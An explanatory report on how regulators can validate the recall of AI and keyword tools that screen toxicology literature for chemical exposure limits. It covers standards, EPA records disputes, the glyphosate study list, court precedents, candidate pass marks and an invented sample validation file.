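A validator can start by reporting recall separately for the groups that a tool seems most likely to miss. Besides human, animal and exposure studies, these include records without an abstract, papers in other languages, company reports, old studies and studies that found no harm. *Epistemonikos*, a paper on a large medical database, shows why this is useful. Its classifier for records with abstracts found 96.8% of systematic reviews and correctly rejected 80.4% of other records. A separate classifier for records without abstracts found 94.1% but rejected only 55.6%. The missing abstracts mostly created extra reading, which is much better than losing relevant records.

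Percentages from small groups are imprecise. If only eight studies in a test found no harm and the tool missed three, the validator should list those three and explain why the tool missed each one. A pattern in the explanations, such as a repeated misreading of "adverse effect", can justify changing the prompt even when there are too few studies to prove a difference.

A second check uses studies that regulators have already relied on. If 12 past assessments each drew on five key studies, the team would have 60 records to run through the tool as they appear in the database, without filling in missing abstracts. If the tool found all 60, the team could conclude with 95% confidence that its recall on similar key studies is at least 95%. But people found all of these studies, so the test provides little evidence about the kinds they overlook. A language model may also have been trained on the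 assessments that name these studies.

The third check is to recalculate the limit. The team takes a finished assessment, removes every study that the tool discarded, and asks an assessor to choose the point of departure again. For long-term inhalation of 1,1,2-trichloroethane, EPA's draft has a human dose of 0.11 ppm, or 110 parts per billion (ppb), and a total uncertainty factor of 300. Dividing the dose by the uncertainty factor gives a limit of 0.37 ppb. The table shows how three hypothetical missed studies would change this limit.

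| Missed study | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term study that found harm at the same dose, removing the tenfold factor | 0.37 ppb | 3.7 ppb |
| Three-month study that found harm at half the dose | 0.37 ppb | 0.18 ppb |
| Three-month study that found harm only at twice the dose | 0.37 ppb | 0.37 ppb |

Each of these misses would lower recall by the same amount, but the first would make the limit ten times too strict, the second would make it twice as lenient as it should be, and the third would not change it.

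Kusa and colleagues' framework suggests reporting how much each limit changed, in which direction, and whether the remaining studies were enough to calculate it at all. Validators should also report whether the assessor reached the same conclusion about which harms the chemical causes, because a missed study can change that conclusion without changing the lowest dose. In a live review, the team can make these comparisons only for missed studies it finds, for example in a sample of the discarded records or in reference lists. The team should decide beforehand how large a change in the limit would require people to screen the rest of the records.

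## Standards and records for a legally binding decision

A regulator who has measured a tool's recall still has to decide whether it is high enough. Neither the main guidance on AI in evidence reviews nor the main government rules on AI appear to set a minimum. They leave that choice to whoever runs the review, but are more specific about what that person must record.

### What the published standards ask for

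In November 2025, four organisations that publish evidence reviews issued a joint policy on AI. They were Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, whose field is the closest to chemical safety. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. A person must oversee the tool, and the review authors remain responsible for the result.

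The four organisations support the aims of RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations for reviewers, tool developers and publishers. Nine of the statement's 13 authors also wrote RAISE, so their endorsement is not independent. The recommendations were still changing when the statement came out.

Review teams have to report the tool's name, version and date, what they used it for, its limitations, and any financial interest they have in it. They also have to justify its use with evidence that it is sound and suits the specific review. Where practical, they should publish the prompts, outputs and code. Flemyng and colleagues provide a template for putting much of this in the protocol.

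A toxicology team could complete that template by citing a test on drug trials with 97% recall. A strict editor would object, because Flemyng and colleagues want evidence from reviews of similar scope and suggest a pilot when a team is unsure. But the statement sets no minimum recall, sample size or confidence level for the editor to apply. It tells teams to consider who will use the review and how much error those users can tolerate, which for an exposure limit is presumably very little.

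The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on treatments for England's health service, published its position on AI in 2024. It accepts that AI may help to screen records, but wants it to augment human involvement, not replace it. NICE sets no minimum recall.

EFSA has had plans for AI since 2021. In *Artificial Intelligence at EFSA*, Gallani (2024) showed the authority's management board a roadmap to 2027 that includes abstract screening, with options to buy, adapt or build a tool. EFSA's 2025 application for testing DistillerSR classifiers uses held-out records, which are labelled records that the classifier did not train on. This is the right kind of test, but it only produces a recall figure, and someone still has to decide what recall is required to pass.

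The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or police investigations. It does not list screening toxicology papers as a high-risk use, so a company could probably use a model to prepare a pesticide dossier without meeting those duties. Even a high-risk system needs only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which its developer must declare.

### Whether literature screening is high-impact AI

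US federal agencies follow Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It requires agencies to test and monitor high-impact tools and to assess their impact before deploying them, but it sets no minimum recall. A tool is high-impact if an agency uses its output as a "principal basis" for a decision with legal or other important consequences for people's health, safety or rights, according to *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026) by Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a campaign group that supports government environmental staff.

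EPA does not class literature screening as a high-impact use of AI. Its 2025 inventory of AI uses has 82 numbered items, some not public. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) reports that EPA classes two items as high-impact: a deployed tool that picks hazardous-waste sites to inspect, and a planned one that looks for violations of lead-paint rules. A third, which searches surveillance video, is "presumed" high-impact, but EPA has not determined that it is.

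The dispute is over the words "principal basis". EPA could argue that a screening tool only produces a reading list, and that people decide whether the chemical is safe. It has used similar reasoning for a pilot that summarises public comments and drafts replies. But if nobody reads a discarded record, the tool's output is the only basis for excluding that study. It may also be a principal basis for the final decision, depending on whether the study would have mattered, which nobody can know without reading it. OMB's list of purposes presumed to be high-impact also appears to include the safety of hazardous chemicals, although EPA could argue that this covers handling chemicals, not reviewing the literature about them.

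EPA wouldn't have to wait for OMB to settle this. In *EPA AI Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, Maslin (2025), the agency's chief AI officer, commits EPA to controls on high-impact uses of AI and on other uses that could harm society. The document assigns this work to a subcommittee with members from across EPA. The subcommittee could ask for an impact assessment of literature screening as a use that could harm society.

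Rules that apply only to AI may also miss keyword filters. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* defines AI to include systems that learn from data, which covers SWIFT-Active Screener but probably not keyword filters, since they don't learn. Yet keyword filters removed more than 100,000 of the 152,205 records in the PFAS project. A standard for screening should therefore apply to any step that leaves records unread, whether or not it uses AI.

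*EPA leans on AI to spur faster chemical reviews* (Borst, 2025) reports that an internal EPA rule also forbids staff to rely on AI-generated answers without thorough verification. The rule could be very strict if EPA applied it to screening. When a language model decides to discard a record, that decision is an AI-generated answer, and the only thorough way to verify it is to read the record. Taken literally, the rule would let staff use a language model to decide which records to read first, but not to reduce the number they read. EPA could reply that checking a sample is thorough enough, but it would then need to say how large the sample must be.

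Lawyers disagree about how much human involvement is enough. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University quoted in National Law Review, calls the "human in the loop" an "impoverished way to think about what agencies owe the public". Her criticism applies to screening because a person can approve a final reading list without seeing what the software removed. Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn actions agencies took with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

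### The request for records on seven chemicals

In March 2026, PEER and its legal counsel, the Free Information Group, asked EPA for records on the agency's use of AI. The request included records on "AI screening tools on 7 chemicals" (PEER, 2026), but PEER did not name the chemicals in its announcement. The request also covered claims that EPA was using AI to monitor its employees' messages.

EPA replied that it had found only two types of relevant record, the inventory, which was already public, and its final impact assessments for high-impact tools. It withheld the assessments under the deliberative process privilege, an exemption that protects internal discussion before a decision. It said it had no records for 13 other categories of document. The two groups announced an appeal on 15 September 2026. No outcome appears to have been reported by early December.

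The groups have a fair argument about the assessments, because it is harder for an agency to present a document it calls final as part of an ongoing discussion. But the title isn't conclusive, since a final assessment can still come before the decision to deploy a tool.

Winning the appeal would probably reveal little about literature screening. EPA writes these assessments for high-impact tools and doesn't class screening as high-impact, so the withheld documents are more likely to concern hazardous-waste inspections. EPA's answer that it had no other records matters more. Watford has described the agency's routine use of AI to screen literature, and EPA names its screening software in published protocols. Perhaps EPA read the request narrowly or searched the wrong offices. Having no validation records for the seven chemicals would be a serious gap, but the reply doesn't prove that EPA has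 none.

The episode shows why validation results belong in the public docket from the start. Otherwise, a requester has to guess what documents exist and describe them well enough for someone else to find them. The request had already taken six months when the groups appealed, while the public had 60 days to comment on EPA's draft for 1,1,2-trichloroethane.

PEER's *EPA Embrace of AI Yields More Questions Than Answers* (2026) objects more broadly that EPA's draft plan for choosing evidence gives no detail on how the agency will use AI, for example in water pollution permits.

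### Glyphosate and a public check for missing studies

EPA has been more open about glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. It is reassessing the chemical's health risks after a federal court threw out the agency's previous finding. On 25 August 2026, it published its search procedure and a list of the studies it had identified, including those published since its last literature review in 2017 (EPA, 2026). It gave the public 30 days to name studies it had missed. *EPA Releases Glyphosate Human Health Open Literature Search Document for Public Comment* (Aidala, 2026) describes this as a request for comment on the "completeness" of the search.

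Publishing the list before the risk assessment is good practice, because a missing study found then can still affect the result. But public comment identifies only studies that someone already knows about and submits. EPA also asked commenters to supply each study's underlying data or explain how to get it. That may be impossible for an old paper or one by another research group, and it could discourage people from reporting omissions. A citation should be enough to check whether the list is complete.

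EPA could compare its list with one produced by another federal agency. Quraishi, Arroyave and colleagues (2026), in *Glyphosate and Glyphosate-Based Herbicides Cancer Hazard Assessment Protocol*, looked for studies of glyphosate and blood cancers in people for the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They searched three databases and the reference lists of earlier reviews. They also searched the full text of a library of worker studies for "glyphosate", "RoundUp" and "AMPA" (a breakdown product), because some papers report a result for glyphosate without naming it in the title, abstract or keywords. They built a second library, on workers who make pesticides, but could search the full text of only about 30% of it.

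No screener could recognise such a paper from its title and abstract, and the database search might miss it altogether. Sampling the excluded records could reveal it only if the checkers read the full papers.

Quraishi and colleagues selected 31 publications to evaluate. If EPA's list contained all 31, the usual formula would put its recall for similar papers at 91% or more, with 95% confidence. That overstates the evidence somewhat, because the papers aren't independent. Six of the eight that followed groups of people over time came from one study of American farmers and pesticide applicators. Still, the comparison would take an afternoon and would identify any of the 31 papers missing from EPA's list.

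Much of the argument since August has been about studies that EPA found and then rejected. Food Safety Magazine's *Items Tagged with 'glyphosate'* reports an expert's concern that the agency had disqualified 78% of the independent studies it identified. In a comment letter carried by Targeted News Service on 4 December, the Center for Food Safety, a campaign group, challenged EPA's criteria for reviewing the literature. Whether or not these critics are right, they can make their case because EPA published what it had found.

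The scientific disagreement has also widened. Gillam's *EPA and HHS Teaming Up on Expanded Review of Glyphosate Weedkiller Safety* (2026) reported that in September officials expanded the review to involve the US health department. In November, NIH researchers released three preprints linking glyphosate to cancer, according to *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, which opposes the chemical. EPA's pesticide office has maintained that there is no link. On 5 December, PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) still described researchers as divided, and EPA does not seem to have released its new assessment by then. If the two agencies reach different conclusions, comparing their study lists will show whether the agencies read different papers or judged the same papers differently.

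### How courts check machine review of documents

American courts have dealt with a similar problem in lawsuits, where each side must hand over the documents the other validly requests. Since *Da Silva Moore* in 2012, judges have generally let parties use ranking software to find those documents. The most useful model for chemical screening is a 2018 order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a price-fixing case against chicken producers, because it sets out a validation test in detail.

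Under that order, a party using ranking software draws a random sample of 3,000 documents from three groups: 500 that its reviewers marked as relevant, 500 that they marked as irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software excluded from review. An expert on the subject then judges all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. The party uses these judgments to estimate recall and gives the other side a table of the results.

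Two features of this test would improve most chemical validations. It samples documents that people rejected as well as those the software rejected, so the recall figure covers the whole process. It also hides the earlier decision from the expert.

The order treats recall of about 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but not proof of one. The final judgement also depends on how many documents the process missed and what they were. An agency shouldn't adopt that range. If a limit depended on five critical studies and recall were 75%, the chance of missing at least one would be about 76%.

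The range is low partly because a party to a lawsuit has a looser duty than EPA. It only has to make a reasonable search, at a cost proportionate to the stakes. Lost documents also do less damage in a lawsuit, since the same fact often appears in several emails and witnesses can testify to it, whereas a toxicity study may exist in only one report. The workers and neighbours whom a chemical limit protects also usually have no lawyers looking for gaps in the search.

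An agency can be more open about the records it discards than companies in court cases usually are. A company won't normally show its opponent thousands of irrelevant internal emails, so the opponent has to rely on samples. Most of the records discarded in chemical screening are citations to published papers, so the agency can publish the list of discards.

### Four possible acceptance rules

The table shows four main ways an agency could set its pass mark and how many relevant records a test would need under each. The percentages are illustrative because no regulator appears to have adopted any of them as a general standard.

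| Rule | What the validator has to show | Relevant records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Match two people | Recall no more than five points below a pair's, on the same records | About 125 |
| Fixed floor | Recall of at least 95%, with 95% confidence | 59 with no misses, or 124 with two |
| Floor that rises with the stakes | At least 90% for a survey of the literature, or 99% for a binding limit | 29 or 299, with no misses |
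| Added reviewer only | People still read every record | None |

Requiring the tool to match a pair of human screeners is the easiest rule to defend in court, because the software then only has to be no worse than current practice. The figure of 125 relevant records assumes that the tool and the pair each miss 2.5% of relevant records, that they never miss the same ones, and that the validator wants an 80% chance of passing. Narrowing the permitted gap from 5 percentage points to 2.5 would require about 500 relevant records.

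The weakness of this rule is that it depends on which screeners the tool is compared with. Pairs kept 97.5% of relevant studies in one trial and 81.7% in the otto-SR test, so a tool with 85% recall would beat the otto-SR pairs but fall well short of those in the other trial. An agency could pass a poor tool by comparing it with tired or inexperienced screeners. Averages also don't capture the risk that an agency using one model for every chemical would miss the same kind of study in every assessment, whereas different teams of people overlook different things.

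A fixed pass mark avoids the comparison. Companies and regulators would know it in advance, and a judge could check whether the test result met it. It should also appeal to people who distrust the agency, because officials couldn't lower it for a particular chemical. Borst quotes Tamara Kneese of the research institute Data & Society, who suspects that the administration's real aim in adopting AI is to reduce environmental protections.

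However, many chemicals have fewer than 59 relevant studies, so a test on their own records could show 95% recall only if people read nearly everything. A tool could also pass while missing the one study that would have set the limit. And a fixed number gives the person building the test a reason to choose easy records, so the rule would have to specify both the required score and how to draw the sample.

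Requiring higher recall when the stakes are higher makes sense in principle. EPA's definition of the weight of the evidence allows methods to suit the decision, and Flemyng and colleagues tell review teams to consider their tolerance for error. A survey that only maps existing research can miss a few papers and still be useful. But most chemicals don't have enough relevant studies to supply the 299 records, with no misses, needed to show 99% recall, so a 99% floor would usually mean that people read everything. Someone also has to judge the stakes before screening, when nobody knows what the studies found, and a manufacturer would have an interest in calling the stakes low.

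Varying the floor by type of record may be more practical than varying it by chemical. For example, people could read every record that appears to describe a study of humans and use the software to sort the rest.

The safest rule is to use AI only as an added reviewer. If two people screen every record first and the tool can only restore records they rejected, it can't lower recall. For rapid reviews, in which one person often screens alone, Flemyng and colleagues suggest adding a tool as the second reviewer, which could only help.

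Replacing the second of two people with a tool is riskier, but the tool doesn't have to be very good. If one person misses 13.4% of relevant studies and the tool's misses are unrelated to that person's, a tool with a recall of about 81% would match the 97.5% recall that pairs of people achieved. With a tool recall of 70%, the combination would reach only 96%. The tool would need a higher recall if it tended to miss the same studies as the person.

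The main drawback of this rule is that it saves little reading. Borst reports that the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, welcomed AI's potential to "significantly reduce review times" but stressed human review and oversight. Those two aims conflict if oversight means reading every abstract. The council also wants AI inputs and outputs to be transparent enough for outsiders to validate and reproduce, a demand that PEER would probably support. Thomas Hartung, a toxicologist at Johns Hopkins University, told Borst that specialists should be the ones using such tools while trust is still being built. Neither Hartung nor the council proposed a recall figure.

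For a binding exposure limit, the best choice is probably a fixed floor for any records that nobody reads, plus a check that the tool keeps every known key study. When a chemical has too few relevant studies to test the floor, people should read all the records and use the tool only as an added reviewer. An agency can use the comparison with human pairs as background, but not as the pass mark.

### A sample validation file

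The file below applies that rule to a solvent, X, for which a search returned 3,000 records. The solvent and all the results are invented. The file starts with decisions that the agency has to make before anyone runs the tool.

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Protocol | Version 1.2, with its date, in the public docket before screening starts |
| Criteria | People, mammals or mammalian cells; exposure to X alone; a comparison group with less or no exposure; any health outcome, including no effect |
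| Pass mark | Recall of at least 95% with 95% confidence, judged on full papers; no known key study missed |
| Tool | A model with downloadable weights, its exact version, an archived copy, and temperature set to zero |
| Exceptions | People read any record that has no abstract or gets no usable answer |
| Responsibility | The name of the assessor who approved the tool, and any financial interest in it |

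Quraishi and colleagues' protocol is a good model for the first entry. It gives the dates of the draft that went to peer review, the revised version and the copy prepared for the website, so a reader can see which came first.

The file includes the whole prompt, not a summary. For solvent X, the main instructions might be:

> Decide whether this record could describe a study of solvent X in people, mammals or mammalian cells. A list of the solvent's other names follows. Include studies that found no effect. If the record covers a mixture and does not say whether any group received X alone, keep it. Discard the record only if its title or abstract clearly shows that it fails one of the criteria. If information is missing, keep the record.

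The next part reports a test on other chemicals, which shows whether the tool is worth trying on this one. Two people independently screened 7,500 randomly selected records on four other solvents without seeing the tool's answers, and read the full papers where necessary. They found 150 relevant studies.

| Evidence | Relevant | Kept | Missed | Recall | Lower 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
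| People | 30 | 29 | 1 | 97% | 85% |
| Animals | 80 | 80 | 0 | 100% | 96% |
| Cells | 40 | 39 | 1 | 98% | 89% |
| All | 150 | 148 | 2 | 99% | 96% |

The tool also kept 1,029 of the 7,350 irrelevant records. The file lists both missed studies and the reason for each miss. One was a survey of dry cleaners whose abstract used only the group name "chlorinated solvents", so the team should check whether solvent X has similar group names.

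The tool passes overall, but 30 human studies are too few to show 95% recall for that group. In case this happened, the protocol required people to read every discarded record that mentions workers, patients or residents.

The team then ran the tool on the 3,000 records for solvent X. It kept all 20 key studies from earlier assessments. People read everything it kept and some of what it discarded.

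| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Unread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the tool | 100 | 400 | 0 | 500 |
| Discarded by the tool | 0 found | 1,240 | 1,260 | 2,500 |

Two people first checked a random 1,000 of the 2,500 discarded records and found nothing relevant. At 95% confidence, the discard pile therefore held at most five relevant studies, and recall was at least 100 ÷ 105, or 95.2%. If they had found one relevant study, the pile could have held up to nine, the lowest plausible recall would have been 92%, and the protocol would have required people to read the remaining 1,500 records.

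The same result is much weaker evidence of recall for human studies. Only 12 of the 100 relevant studies were of people, and if all five possible misses were also human studies, recall for that group could be as low as 12 ÷ 17, or 71%. Reviewers therefore read another 240 discarded records that mentioned workers, patients or residents, and found nothing relevant there either. A human study could remain unread only if its title and abstract mentioned none of those groups.

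In total, people read 1,740 of the 3,000 records, so the tool saved 42% of the reading. That figure excludes the 7,500 records in the earlier test. The test would be worth the effort only if the agency used the same tool on several solvents.

The file also lists all 2,500 discarded records. Three entries might look like this:

| Record | Title | Tool's reason | Read by a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
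| 0412 | Solvent X in groundwater near a landfill | No health outcome | No |
| 1630 | Mutations in bacteria exposed to six solvents | Not people, mammals or mammalian cells | Yes, random check |
| 2204 | Hearing loss in aircraft workers who use degreasers | No exposure to X | Yes, targeted check |

The full list should include each record's DOI or database number and the model's raw answer. The stated reason for an exclusion is not always reliable, but it helps readers spot suspicious ones. For example, a union scientist could search the list for "workers", find record 2204 and ask what was in the degreaser. For a confidential company report, the agency can publish a report number and a general description.

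The file ends with the conditions that would make the validation out of date. The team should repeat the test on the other solvents if anyone changes the model, the prompt or the criteria. The team should also stop using the tool if it is rerun on the fixed set of labelled records and discards a relevant one it used to keep.

A new search needs its own check of the discarded records, because the first check covered only the original 3,000. A large change in the share of records the tool keeps is also a warning. For solvent X the share was 17%, and a fall to 5% in the next search could mean that the literature or the tool had changed.

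Missed studies may also turn up later, in public comments or reference lists. The team should add each one to the file and explain why the tool discarded it. If six were found, recall would be below 95% and the validation would have failed. Even one missed study would be enough if it changed the exposure limit, and people would then have to read the remaining 1,260 records before the agency finalized its decision.
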